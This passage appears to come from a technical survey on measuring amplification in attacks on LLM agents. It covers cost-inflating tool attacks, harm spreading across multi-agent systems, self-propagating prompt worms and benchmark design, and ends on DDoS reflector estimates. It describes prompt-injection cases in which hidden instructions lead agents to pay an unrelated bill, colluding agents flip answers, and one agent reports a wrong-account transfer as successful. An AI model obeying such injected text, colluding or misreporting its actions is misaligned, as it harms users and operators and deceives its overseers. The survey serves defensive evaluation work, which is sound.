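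The incident also affects how an evaluator should choose a baseline. Completed runs are the right reference for how many calls a task normally takes. But to judge whether an extreme run points to an attack, an evaluator also has to know how extreme ordinary failures can be. Suppose an agent makes 10 calls in each of 999 runs and 15,000 calls in one more run that fails by accident. The median is 10 and the mean is about 25. An attack that causes 100 calls is ten times the median, but only four times the mean and less than 1% of the calls in the failed run.

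A small baseline would probably miss that accident. The chance of seeing it is about 2 per cent in 20 runs, and 0.3 per cent in the three runs that Zheng and Chen used for each task. The evaluator can instead cause ordinary faults on purpose, such as a damaged record, a tool that returns an error or a website that doesn't load. If a damaged record sets off as many calls as a malicious one, the attacker's wording contributes little, and the operator needs to fix how the host handles errors.

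## How harm spreads between agents

When several agents share a job, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a single attack can cause mistakes by agents the attacker never reached. An amplification factor can describe this too, with harm in place of tokens or actions. Harm is harder to put in a ratio than bytes, which an evaluator can count, because measuring it requires a scale, a judge to place each outcome on that scale, and a boundary between the harm that entered with the attack and the harm that spread from there.

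An amplification factor is a ratio, so the severity scale needs a meaningful zero. If a company grades incidents from 1 (trivial) to 5 (disastrous), a disaster scores five times as high as a trivial incident. If it numbers the same grades from 0 to 4, the ratio becomes infinite for the same incidents. The factor also depends on which agents the evaluator counts as attacked. Suppose five agents read a document that an attacker has altered, and all five go equally wrong. The factor is 5 if the evaluator counts one agent as attacked, but 1 if the evaluator counts all five.

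### Comparing paired runs

*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how harm spreads in a simulated financial company. Its seven agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, handle policy, risk, fraud, compliance, customer service, market analysis and portfolios. A router decides which agent works next, and a decision engine approves or rejects requests. Before the customer service agent can transfer money, four other agents must check the request and the decision engine must approve it.

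The measurement has five steps:

1. The evaluator resets the company's database and runs a request without an attack.
2. The evaluator resets the database again and runs the same request with an attack.
3. A set of rules and two AI judges score how far each agent's output deviates from its output in the clean run. The average of the three scores is the agent's deviation.
4. The evaluator adds up the deviation of the attacked agents (local deviation) and of all the agents that took part (global deviation).
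5. The evaluator divides global by local deviation to get the harm amplification (HA).

If the attacked agent deviates by 0.2 and the other agents by 0.6 in total, HA is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

The rules compare the clean and attacked outputs by their numbers, their wording, the accounts and customers they name, whether they approve or reject the request, and whether they block it. The score for numbers is 1 minus the share of numbers that appear in both outputs. If the clean output contains 40 and 650 and the attacked one contains 5 and 650, they share one number out of three, for a score of about 0.67. The scores measure how much the outputs differ, which is not quite the same as how much damage they do, since a wrong account scores 1 whether it receives ten dollars or ten million.

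One recorded run shows how a small change can spread from one agent to another. A user asked for a risk check followed by a transfer of $3,875. The risk agent found that the customer had a medium risk rating but reported a low one. The decision engine, which is supposed to reject transfers at medium risk, approved this one. The customer service agent then sent the money to the wrong account. It told the user that the money had reached the right one, so an evaluator who read only the final answer would have seen nothing wrong.

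### Four types of attack

Rahman and colleagues tested four types of attack, each in three scenarios. The table shows the results without any defence.

| Attack | HA | Attack success | Malicious impact | Local deviation | Global deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 3.91 | 58% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Several compromised agents working together | 1.47 | 69% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 1.09 |
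| Corrupted information that agents share | 1.64 | 71% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| Delayed or recurring attack | 1.49 | 60% | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.12 |

Each HA value is an average over three scenarios, so it differs slightly from global deviation divided by local deviation. An attack counts as successful if it takes effect, nothing blocks it, and the system still completes the task. Malicious impact is a separate score from 0 to 1 for how badly the whole run went, weighted equally between rules and AI judges. Even clean runs scored between 0.04 and 0.06.

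The three main measures rank the attacks differently. A single compromised agent has the highest HA but comes last in attack success, malicious impact and global deviation. Corrupted shared information succeeds most often, and delayed attacks have the largest impact. An operator who used HA to decide what to fix first would start with the attack that did the least harm by the other measures.

Much of the difference in HA comes from how many agents are counted in the denominator. Suppose five agents each deviate by 0.2. If one agent was attacked, HA is 1.0 ÷ 0.2, or 5. If three were attacked, HA is 1.0 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, although the total deviation is the same. Rahman and colleagues similarly attribute the low HA of attacks on several agents to local deviation that is already large at the start.

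The portfolio scenarios show this most clearly. In three of the attack types, the attack targeted both the portfolio manager and the financial analyst, and probably few other agents took part, so the harm had few left to spread to. Within each type, these scenarios had the lowest HA (1.09, 1.04 and 1.00) and the highest attack success (84, 88 and 100 per cent).

Success rates also varied widely between scenarios, which the averages do not show. Delayed attacks succeeded in about 19 per cent of attempts in one scenario and 100 per cent in another. These percentages are based on few attempts, apparently about 16 per scenario, because the attack took effect only on every third request.

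HA also depends on the judge. In one scenario with corrupted shared information, it would be about 3.1 with only the first AI judge's scores, 2.8 with the second judge's, and 1.8 with the rules. Rahman and colleagues don't name the models that acted as judges, so another team couldn't reproduce those scores exactly.

Random variation between runs can also look like spreading harm. A language model rarely writes the same text twice, so two clean runs would differ somewhat, but Rahman and colleagues don't report by how much. Suppose the attacked agent deviates by 0.16 and, by chance alone, each of four other agents deviates by 0.05. HA would be 0.36 ÷ 0.16, or 2.25, even though no harm had spread. An evaluator could estimate this effect by scoring pairs of clean runs in the same way.

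### When a lower HA is no improvement

HA cannot fall below 1, because the deviation of the attacked agents is in both the numerator and the denominator. A value of 1 means that the other agents didn't deviate, but the attacked agents may still have done serious damage. HA is undefined if the attacked agents don't deviate.

One reported HA is 0.993, which the definition rules out. The error is tiny, but another result in the same scenario suggests that rounding isn't the only cause. One AI judge gave the attacked agents an average score of 0.35 and all agents, including the attacked ones, an average of 0.33, so its global scores can't simply be the sum of its scores for individual agents.

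HA can also fall while global deviation stays the same. Rahman and colleagues tested a defence called IntegrityGuard, which checks each agent's output against its task and tool results and replaces suspicious outputs with a blocking message. In one scenario with a single compromised agent, HA fell from 3.44 to 1.52, but global deviation stayed at 0.55. Local deviation rose from 0.16 to 0.36, probably because a blocking message is very different from the agent's usual output.

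In that scenario, the defence reduced attack success from 44 to 6 per cent and the deviation of the other agents (global minus local) from 0.39 to 0.19. Part of the decrease in deviation may occur because the router is told to end the task after a block, and agents that never start work add nothing to the total.

In a scenario with corrupted shared information, global deviation rose from 0.83 to 1.16 under the same defence, while HA fell from 2.29 to 1.47. The additional deviation probably arose because the defence itself changed what the agents did, since attack success fell from 86 per cent to zero. The defence also reduced the share of harmless requests that the system handled properly from 92 to 48 per cent, a drop that HA doesn't reflect.

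A defence can also raise HA while making attacks less successful. LlamaFirewall, which checks tool calls before an agent makes them, reduced attack success in the first of these scenarios from 44 to 30 per cent, but HA rose from 3.44 to 4.38, mostly because local deviation fell to 0.13. Judged by HA alone, the defence would look worse than having no defence. Readers need to see local deviation, global deviation and attack success alongside the ratio to tell what a defence achieved.

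Rahman and colleagues describe HARP as a controlled study rather than a guarantee about deployed systems. The company's data and tools are simulated, and harm may spread more or less in other industries or with other arrangements of agents. The study excludes malicious tools, tampering during a model's training, and attackers who adapt to the defences. HARP also requires the full trace of each run, which an outside evaluator may not be able to get.

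### A group compared with a single agent

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, measure whether a group of agents is more vulnerable than one agent that faces the same attack. They study multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. An orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work, then makes the final decision. The standard setup has five debating agents, one round of debate and GPT-4o as the model. The benchmark has 3,958 test cases built from 356 tasks, and its amplification factor is:

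amplification factor = result for the debating group ÷ result for a single agent

The result can be the share of correct answers that an attack turns wrong, the share of tasks with an unauthorised read or write, or the increase in token use. Unlike HA, this factor can fall below 1, which means the group weakens the attack.

Debate often helped with factual questions. When the attack added false documents to the agents' reference material, the factor for wrong answers was 0.74. In one case, the false documents named John Clarke as a winner of the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. Three of the five agents accepted this claim, but the orchestrator compared the evidence and correctly chose John Clauser. A single agent given the same documents answered Clarke. The comparison somewhat favours the group, because two of its five agents had clean reference material.

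Debate between agents could also make the harm worse. In one case, a user asked for an address update, and instructions hidden in a file told the agents to read an unrelated bill that contained a request for payment. A single agent read the bill but changed only the address. In a group of five, two agents initially recommended paying. After one round of debate all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money.

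Dividing by the single agent's result gives an undefined value when that result is zero. The table gives five results for unauthorised reads and writes, with the single agent's rates calculated from the published factors.

| Attack and its goal | Single agent | Group | Factor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False documents, wrong answer | 0% | 36% | Infinite | 36 points |
| Altered tool description, higher cost | 0% | 29% | Infinite | 29 points |
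| Altered tool description, unauthorised read | 98% | 100% | 1.02 | 2 points |
| Instructions in a file, higher cost | 23% | 70% | 3.00 | 46 points |
| Instructions in a file, unauthorised read | 50% | 96% | 1.93 | 46 points |

Two more factors are infinite, with group rates of 34 and 40 per cent. An infinite factor means that the single agent never overstepped in the tasks tested, not that the harm is unlimited. An agent that oversteps in none of 100 tasks could still have a true rate as high as about 3 per cent. With a group rate of 29 per cent, the factor would then be about 10. The difference between the group and single-agent rates, in percentage points, avoids division by zero. By this measure, the last two attacks in the table gained equally from the group, although their factors differ.

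In one comparison, the single agent overstepped on all 100 tasks, so the factor couldn't exceed 1. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point this out, and they dismiss two other factors, 2.00 and 0.00, as noise because each rests on no more than two tasks per side.

The rate of unauthorised actions does not account for severity. Agents answering a factual question have no permission to write anything, so if the orchestrator saves its own analysis to a file, that counts as much as an unauthorised payment. In another experiment, the orchestrator created such files while answering correctly. Some of the actions behind the infinite amplification factors may therefore be fairly harmless.

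The cost factor also needs care because it compares token use relative to each system's normal level, not the number of tokens added. In one test, token use rose to 111 per cent of normal for the group and about 179 per cent for the single agent, a factor of 0.62. If the single agent normally uses 1,000 tokens and the group 10,000, the attack adds about 790 tokens to the single agent's task and 1,100 to the group's. The group's increase is larger in absolute terms even though the factor is below 1.

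A group can also fail even when its honest agents keep their correct answers. With GPT-4o, when three of five agents colluded on the same wrong answer, 28.3 per cent of the answers that had been correct became wrong, but at most 3.26 per cent of the honest agents that started with a correct answer switched to a wrong one. In one of these cases, the honest agents became less certain and the orchestrator followed the colluding majority. The attack changed only 6.9 per cent of answers with GPT-5 and 3.3 per cent with GPT-6 Astra.

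### Small changes in agents, a large change in the system

An experiment with six agents produced a much larger gap between local and global effects. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, attacked one agent through a tool and compared the system with a normal run of the same task. They described the state of the agents in numbers and calculated:

deviation = size of the change in the state ÷ size of the normal state × 100

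No single agent deviated by more than 3.00 per cent, but the system as a whole deviated by 51.78 per cent, more than 17 times as much. Shi and colleagues conclude that an attack can look minor in each agent while its effects build up across the system. An operator who monitors agents one at a time might therefore miss it.

The factor of 17 may come more from how Shi and colleagues combined the six states than from communication between agents. Their description of the pilot doesn't explain the method, and adding the states together could make small changes look large. Suppose one agent's state is 100 and another's is −90, so the total is 10. If an attack moves them to 103 and −87.3, each changes by 3 per cent, but the total rises to 15.7, an increase of 57 per cent. That percentage is large only because the two normal states nearly cancel out. Shi and colleagues also report no repeated runs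 or margin of error, and a change in a numerical state isn't necessarily harmful.

An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIARENA*, measure propagation without a ratio of global to local harm. They put one malicious agent into six existing multi-agent systems and ran 1,356 test cases that cover hijacking, disruption and theft of information. Their Propagation Vulnerability Index is an average of attack success rates that gives more weight to agents further from the final answer:

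index = sum over agents of (distance × attack success rate) ÷ sum of distances

Suppose three agents are one, two and three steps from the answer, and attacks through them succeed 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. The index is 50 per cent. Reversing the success rates raises it to 70 per cent, because attacks from far away are then more likely to reach the answer. The index can't be inflated by a small denominator, but it doesn't count how many agents an attack affects on the way.

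Whether an attack succeeds depends on the agents' roles as well as the connections between them. In a preliminary experiment, An and colleagues kept the connections the same and changed the roles. An attack that nearly always succeeded with one set of roles could be largely ineffective with another. Systems with an agent that criticises the others' work were generally more secure.

Attacks can also fail because a system isn't very capable. On programming tasks with GPT-4o mini, hijacking succeeded in 20 per cent of cases against a system called CAMEL and 48 per cent against one called AgentVerse. But without an attack, CAMEL solved only 14 per cent of the tasks, compared with 58 per cent for AgentVerse. An and colleagues attribute much of CAMEL's apparent resistance to its low capability, since a system that often fails to follow its user's instructions may also fail to follow an attacker's.

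Defences had uneven effects. Repeating the original task to the agents reduced the rate of hijacking of the programming system MetaGPT from 79 to 10 per cent, but increased the rate of information theft from 60 to 72 per cent. An evaluator who tested only hijacking would have recommended this defence and missed the increase in theft. The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a small Qwen2.5 model. These models are now old, and the rates may be quite different with current ones.

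### Prompts that spread by themselves

Some malicious inputs make agents forward them to other agents, which forward them again. Evaluators can measure this spread by counting affected agents, which is easier than scoring harm. The count doesn't distinguish an agent that only forwards a message from one that also leaks its user's data.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) studied such prompts in AI email assistants in *Here Comes the AI Worm*. The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, according to the review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In one configuration, about one in five messages the assistants generated compromised a new assistant. The review treats this as evidence that such an attack is feasible, though the test took place in a controlled environment, not on public email systems.

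To estimate how fast an attack would spread, an evaluator needs to know how often the agents communicate and with whom, as well as the success rate per message. If one in five messages compromises its recipient, an assistant that sends 5 messages a day would compromise about one new assistant daily, and one that sends 50 would compromise about ten, as long as most recipients are still unaffected.

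Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated much larger groups in *Agent Smith*. In each round, the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair asked the other a question. The attack began with one altered image in one agent's memory. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the one million agents were infected, meaning they carried the image and behaved harmfully.

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with a formula from the study of infectious diseases:

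change in c per round = β × c × (1 − c) ÷ 2 − γ × c

Here c is the share of agents that carry the image, β is the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The equation divides by 2 because each agent asks the question only half the time. If β is more than twice γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise the image eventually disappears. For example, with β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, 75 per cent of agents end up carrying the image. If γ rises to 0.4, it eventually disappears.

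For an infection that spreads between agents, as for loops between servers, the rate of growth is more informative than the total. Dividing the final number of infected agents by the one agent attacked at the start would give a factor of about a million, which mostly reflects the size of the simulation. By Gu and colleagues' formula, with β at 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, and the factor for the same attack would be a thousand times higher. But the rate from this simulation applies to agents that meet at random and all use the same model, and most real agents communicate with a much narrower set of partners.

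*AgentWorm* (2026) reports a rate of this kind, the number of new infections that each infected agent causes per cycle of interaction:

new infections per cycle = number of contacts × attack success rate

For the model MiniMax-M2.5, the result is 5 × 0.84, or 4.20 new infections per cycle. This assumes that each agent has five contacts, and an agent with only one would cause 0.84 new infections per cycle. The experiments tested chains of up to five hops from one agent to the next, with ten chains for each condition, but the wider outbreak was calculated rather than tested.

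*AgentWorm* labels this rate R<sub>0</sub> in its graphs, but in epidemiology R<sub>0</sub> means the number of new cases that one case causes before it ends. That number is much higher than the rate per cycle here. The calculation assumes that 5 per cent of infections end in each cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average and could cause 84 new ones if there were always enough unaffected agents. A rate above 1 per cycle is therefore more than enough for an outbreak. Even at 0.1 per cycle, each infection would cause about two more before it ended.

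## Designing a benchmark that others can repeat

A second team can check an amplification factor only if the first team recorded the system boundary, the attacker's access, the task set, the baseline runs, how they reset the environment, the number of repeats, the stopping rule and the usage the provider reported.

### Before the first run

The system boundary determines whose resource use counts. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the models on their own machine, could include energy and memory, while Zhang and colleagues counted only what providers reported. Without a stated boundary, a factor can miss work done elsewhere, such as background processes that an agent leaves running. The boundary should also include the host. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how command-line agents respond to hidden instructions. They used a simple host, Mini-SWE-Agent, and note that their absolute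 rates apply only to that host.

The attacker's access means what the attacker controls and knows. In all six of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, the attacker controls what one approved tool returns but has no passwords and no way into the victim's machine. Because this access is the same throughout, differences between the attacks don't come from unequal privileges.

What an attacker knows can matter as much as what the attacker controls. In *AgentDojo*, a widely used test of prompt injection, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied whether the malicious message addressed the user and the model by name. The attack succeeded in 45.8 per cent of cases with no names, 47.7 per cent with both correct names, and 23.2 per cent with the wrong user's name. An attacker who is unsure of the names does better to leave them out, and a benchmark that supplies them has to say so. A benchmark should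 also report the number of attempts, because the success rate rose by another 10 per cent when Debenedetti and colleagues chose the most effective of four messages for each task.

The choice of tasks can bias the results before any attack starts. Zhou and colleagues ran each candidate task five times without an attack and discarded it if the agent failed to call a tool in two or more runs. This is reasonable, because an agent that answers from memory doesn't call the malicious tool, but it means the results apply only to requests that reach the tool. If all requests normally cost the same and a tenth of them reach the tool, an attack that multiplies the cost of those requests by 100 raises the operator's total bill about elevenfold. Zhou and colleagues also screened the tasks with only one model, Qwen-3-32B, before using them to test all six models.

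Task sets change over time, so a result should include the task set's version number. AgentDojo started with 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, while *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) used a version with 949.

### Baselines, resets and repeats

In *INFUSE*, the agent does each task once without an attack and then again under each attack that fits the task. The benchmark has 720 harmless runs, one for each of 40 tasks on 18 models, and 41,824 attacked runs. One harmless run per task is enough to estimate an average completion rate, but an amplification benchmark with the same design would use that run as the denominator of dozens of amplification factors. If the run happened to use 5,000 tokens on a task that usually takes 10,000, all of those factors would be twice as high as they should be.

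Each run must also start from the same state. Otherwise an attack might empty a test account, and the next baseline run would fail for lack of money. Rahman and colleagues reset their database before every run, but their delayed attacks depend on how many requests have passed, so they kept that count separately. Nguyen and colleagues started every run in a new container, an isolated environment with its own files.

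A provider's cache is harder to reset because the evaluator doesn't control it. Zhang and colleagues compared two spending rules on the same 24 tasks, and each rule went first on half of them. Under a fixed limit, the agent succeeded in 4 of 12 tasks when that rule went first and 9 of 12 when it went second. Cached input is cheaper, so the later sessions could probably get further before reaching the limit. The evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten and the two groups contained different tasks. Alternating the order still takes little effort, and it stops such an effect from always favouring the same condition.

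Nguyen and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and attack once. With tens of thousands of runs, their overall success rate is fairly precise, but nobody can tell how much the results for any single combination vary. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination in their main comparison at least five times.

### Stopping rules and runs that hit a limit

A run can end because the agent finishes or reaches a limit on turns, tokens, time or money. *INFUSE* specifies a turn limit and a cost cap for every task, so another team can apply the same ones. Zhang and colleagues' records of their main sessions include the model's identifier and the token counts, but not the turn limit, the caching policy, the version of the price list or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Outsiders can't tell which sessions ended at a limit, and they can't rerun the tests because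 the code isn't public.

A limit on the number of calls makes the measured factor too low if it stops the attacked run early. Suppose again that the first input has 1,000 tokens, each tool result adds 500, and a baseline run takes two calls and 2,500 tokens. An attacked run of 20 calls would use 115,000 tokens, 46 times the baseline. If the host stops it after ten calls, it uses 32,500 tokens, 13 times the baseline. The limit halves the number of calls but cuts the factor by more than two thirds, because later calls use more tokens. The baseline total stays the same because that run finishes long before the limit.

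Statisticians call such a result censored, because the evaluator knows only that the true value is at least 13. The evaluator should report it as censored, along with the share of runs that hit the limit. Leaving these runs out would be worse, since they usually use the most resources. If fewer than half the runs hit the limit and those runs have the highest factors, the median is still correct because, unlike the mean and the maximum, it doesn't depend on how high those factors would have gone.

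### Why tokens and cost need separate records

The provider's count is the best record of token usage. A host that estimates usage itself may split text into tokens differently from the model, and it can't count reasoning tokens that the provider bills for but doesn't show. For each call, the evaluator needs separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens, along with the date of the price list.

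At full price, Zhang and colleagues' 20 sessions on Groq would have cost 1.90 cents in total, and their 20 sessions on Mistral would have cost 1.59 cents. After discounts for cached input, the Groq sessions cost more than twice as much as the Mistral sessions.

An amplification factor in dollars depends on the provider's discounts as well as the attack, and it goes out of date when prices change. With the separate token counts, another team can recalculate the cost at later prices.

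### Summarising skewed results

In most agent experiments, many runs end quickly and a few last a very long time. Zhang and colleagues' 11 runs of one attack on Llama 3.3 are an extreme case, in which the upper quartile of the CAF was 46, far below the maximum.

The standard deviation was 3.08 times the mean. For 11 results that can't be negative, the highest possible ratio is the square root of 11, or about 3.3, and it occurs only if ten of the results are zero. A ratio of 3.08 therefore means that one run accounts for nearly the whole total. The published figures imply a mean of roughly 240, but without the highest run, it would be less than 20.

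| Statistic | Question it answers | Value for these 11 runs | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | What happens in a typical run? | 1 | Ignores rare, expensive runs |
| Mean | What will a large number of runs cost in total? | About 240 | Can depend on a single run |
| 95th percentile | What budget would cover 19 runs out of 20? | Too few runs to estimate | Needs a large sample |
| Maximum | How bad did it get? | 2,436.5 | Tends to rise with the number of runs |

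Zhang and colleagues grouped 11 model identifiers into six families, so some of the variation between runs in the same family may come from differences in version or provider rather than chance.

Five runs are too few to find rare results reliably. If a very long run occurs one time in 11, five runs will miss it 62 per cent of the time. An evaluator would need 32 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Comparing one attack's maximum over 5 runs with another's maximum over 50 is unfair, because the larger set is more likely to include a rare long run.

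The choice of statistic can also reverse a ranking. Among the sessions with a listed price, an attack that starts small and grows later had a median cost of 58 cents, a mean of 53 cents and a maximum of 72 cents (19 sessions). An attack that adjusts to the agent's behaviour had a median of 8 cents, a mean of 34 cents and a maximum of $1.37 (14 sessions). The first attack is worse for an operator with thousands of affected sessions because its mean is higher, but the second is worse for an operator who worries about a single large bill. Even the ranking is uncertain, because the samples are small and include a mix of models.

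Significance tests don't measure the size of an effect. Zhang and colleagues used a rank-based test to check whether the adjusting attack led to higher CAFs than harmless use. The median under attack was about 9 times the harmless median for GPT-4o mini and about 26 times for Nemotron, yet both comparisons had a p-value of 0.03. With five runs on each side and no overlap between them, the test can't give a lower p-value, however much higher the CAFs under attack are.

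### Too few harmless runs

Evaluators tend to spend their budget on attacks, but the harmless runs supply the denominator of every amplification factor, so an error there affects them all. None of the nine harmless sessions that Zhang and colleagues could price cost more than ten cents. But even if 28 per cent of harmless sessions cost more than that, a sample of nine would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time.

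The most expensive attack cost 136 times as much as the most expensive harmless session. If a tenth harmless session had cost 25 cents, the ratio would have been about 14. Harmless sessions cost 1.4 cents on average, so 100 more would have cost about $1.40, less than half the cost of the most expensive attack.

### What existing security benchmarks record

The best-known benchmarks for agent security record whether an attack works, and most of them also record whether the agent still does its job.

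| Benchmark | What it tests | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Hidden instructions in tool results, over several calls | Attack success; tasks completed with and without an attack |
| InjecAgent | Hidden instructions in one simulated tool result | Attack success |
| Agent Security Bench | Several kinds of attack and defence, with over 400 tools | Attack success and related rates |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests from the user, with 104 simulated tools | Whether the agent complies, and how harmful the result is |
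| INFUSE | Hidden instructions met during long command-line tasks | Attack success; tasks completed |

*InjecAgent* (2024) reports separate success rates for valid responses and for all test cases. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it gives the model a single malicious tool result. This leaves hardly any loop in which resource use could grow. Rahman and colleagues find that neither Agent Security Bench nor AgentHarm measures amplification. AgentHarm scores how harmful an outcome is but doesn't relate that harm to the size of the input.

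AgentDojo comes closest to measuring disruption. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's resistance to denial of service by the share of tasks it completes under attack. Attacks lowered that share by 10 to 25 percentage points for most models. But this measure would miss attacks that multiply the resources a task uses and leave the answer correct, as most of the attacks by Zhou and colleagues did, because AgentDojo would count the task as completed.

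AgentDojo's pass/fail checks also hide partial effects. One attack in its travel tasks tries to make the agent book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. The attack counts as a success only if the agent does both, so its success rate was 0 per cent even though the agent often did one of them.

Recent versions are larger but use the same scoring. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations of tasks, with automatic checks of what changed after each run. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used version 1.2.1, which still checks whether the agent completed the user's task and the attacker's goal. The study added a looser count that includes incomplete attempts at the harmful action, which changes what counts as a success but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

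AgentDojo and *INFUSE* could probably add amplification factors without new attacks. Both already run each task with and without an attack, and the host could save the provider's token counts for both runs. AgentDojo's tasks take up to 18 tool calls, so its baselines would also be more realistic than those from Zhou and colleagues' single-tool tasks.

### An audit of what benchmarks cover

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, checked which kinds of attack the public benchmarks cover. They took 932 papers from a database of security research on language models and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack. After merging duplicates, they had 2,521 attacks. They sorted these into a grid with six columns for the technique and four rows for the attacker's aim (bypassing safety training, hijacking tools, stealing information or disrupting the service). They then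 read the documentation of six benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and marked which cells each one tests.

The six benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, and none in the row for disrupting the service. Published attacks in that row increase token use up to 46-fold and delays 100-fold. Far fewer of the papers mention attacks that disrupt a service (49) than mention jailbreaks (712), which are attempts to get past a model's safety training.

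The 6 in 24 figure gives every cell the same weight. Weighting each cell by its number of attack types would raise coverage to about 80 per cent. Iyer and colleagues reject the weighted figure because it measures what researchers have studied rather than what threatens operators. The row for service disruption is empty under either method.

The sorting is less reliable than the main finding. Reviewers judged 92 per cent of a sample of 200 classifications correct, and a second AI model chose the same cell in about 80 per cent of cases. The grid lists no attacks that steal information through hidden instructions, although AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test for them. But Iyer and colleagues matched the benchmarks to the grid by hand, so these errors can't be why the row is empty.

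The choice of benchmarks matters more, because the audit leaves out Agent Security Bench, AgentHarm and BenchOverflow. BenchOverflow measures excessively long output, and Iyer and colleagues cite it as evidence elsewhere in the paper. The finding therefore applies to the six benchmarks they examined and doesn't rule out that such a benchmark exists.

Iyer and colleagues call for a benchmark that records the tokens, delay and cost of each request, and whether the answer was correct. It should also state the attacker's budget, such as the number of requests per minute, and the defender's capacity. They correctly note that none of the six benchmarks records tokens, delay or cost. They say the same of their other proposed measures, but AgentDojo does check whether the agent solves the user's task under attack.

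Request rate, output tokens per request and server capacity are much more useful together. If an attacker can send five requests a minute and each one triggers 20,000 output tokens, the server has to generate 100,000 tokens a minute, or about 1,670 a second. With the same amplification factor, this takes up about 17 per cent of the capacity of a server that can generate 10,000 tokens a second, but less than 2 per cent for one that can generate 100,000.

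### Running the tests safely

An amplification test can easily become an attack on outside systems, so evaluators isolate it from them. *INFUSE* runs each agent in a container with restricted network access and a core file system that the agent can't change. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator for the same reason.

Simulated tools can still show what would have happened. In Rahman and colleagues' simulated financial company, a transfer changes the balance in a test database, so the evaluator can see that money went to the wrong account even though no real money moved. A tool that always returns the same text is just as safe, but it doesn't show where the money would have gone.

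Some measurements require a commercial provider, such as how much of the input it serves from its cache. Zhang and colleagues used only their own accounts and their own malicious tools, with limits on turns and spending. The host or the provider has to enforce such limits, because the agent under test may fail to stop. With a spending cap, the evaluator also knows the approximate maximum cost in advance. For example, 200 sessions capped at $1 each can cost little more than $200, even if every session slightly exceeds its cap on the last call.

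A cost cap is a stopping rule, and setting it too low can spoil the measurement. The simplest attack in Zhang and colleagues' study had a median cost of $1.29 in the sessions with a price. A $1 cap would have cut off at least half of those sessions, and the evaluator would have learned only that the median was at least about $1. The evaluator can do a few trial runs with a low cap to see how fast costs rise, then set the final cap.

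Researchers can answer some questions from recorded runs at no further cost or risk, as Zhang and colleagues did when they calculated the effect of shorter sessions. But they needed new sessions to test dropping old tool results, because a recording can't show how an agent would have reacted to a change.

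## How many systems are exposed

An amplification factor describes one system, or an average over several. The total threat also depends on how many such systems an attacker can reach, how much each one can send, and how often attackers use them. Network researchers have measured these with internet-wide scans, speed tests and decoy servers. For agents, the closest published work consists of a search through public code, a catalogue of bug reports and a set of decoys that imitate an exposed language model.

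### The largest possible attack

Leverett and Kaplan (2017), in *Towards estimating the untapped potential*, estimated the size of an attack using every reflector on the IPv4 internet at once. They used weekly scans for DNS, NTP, SSDP and SNMP to calculate the average number of reflectors in each country over 2016, then multiplied by Rossow's amplification factors. The total was about 28,055 terabits per second.

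No real attack could come close to that, because a server can't send data faster than its connection allows. Leverett and Kaplan therefore limited each reflector to the median connection speed in its country, using speed tests collected by the research project M-Lab. The estimate fell to 108.49 terabits per second, about 0.39 per cent of the first figure. (The paper misprints this share as 0.0038 per cent.) Upload speed was the limit for most reflectors, so the estimate is largely a sum of upload speeds.

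Suppose a home device can upload one megabit per second. An attacker can fill that connection by sending about 1,800 bits per second if the amplification factor is 557, or about 32,000 if it is 31. The victim receives one megabit per second in both cases, so the higher factor reduces how much the attacker has to send but doesn't make the attack larger.

Leverett and Kaplan conclude that clean-up efforts should start with fast networks. In their example, ten reflectors in a data centre with one-gigabit connections can send 10 gigabits per second. A group of 100 household devices with one-megabit uploads can send only 0.1, although ranking by number of devices would put the households first.

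The estimate is about 90 times the size of the largest attack they knew of, which sent 1.2 terabits per second at the DNS company Dyn. It is now out of date, and it was rough even for 2016. People probably run most speed tests at home, so a country's median speed may be far too low for its data centres. The estimate also assumes that the networks in between could carry all the traffic and that an attacker could send enough requests, which could make it too high.

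In *DDoS Never Dies?*, Kopp, Dietzel and Hohlfeld (2021) based their estimate on real attacks seen between September 2019 and April 2020 at a large European internet exchange, where more than 900 networks pass data to each other. They multiplied the average traffic per reflector by the number of reflectors they saw in one week, which gave at least 0.875 terabits per second. This is less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate, but it includes only reflectors that attackers were already using and that were visible from one exchange.

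Their data also show that the number of reflectors is a poor predictor of an attack's size. The average attack through Memcached, a database caching program, reached 2.7 gigabits per second with 36 reflectors, while the average DNS attack used 776 to reach 2.3. Each Memcached server therefore sent roughly 25 times as much traffic as each DNS server.

### Counting usable amplifiers

An attacker can use a server with a vulnerable protocol only if forged requests can reach it. Some networks check the sender's address on incoming packets and discard packets whose address can't be genuine. Hu and colleagues therefore looked for IPv6 networks without this check before they looked for amplifiers. They could not have scanned every address, since IPv6 has 2<sup>96</sup> times as many as IPv4.

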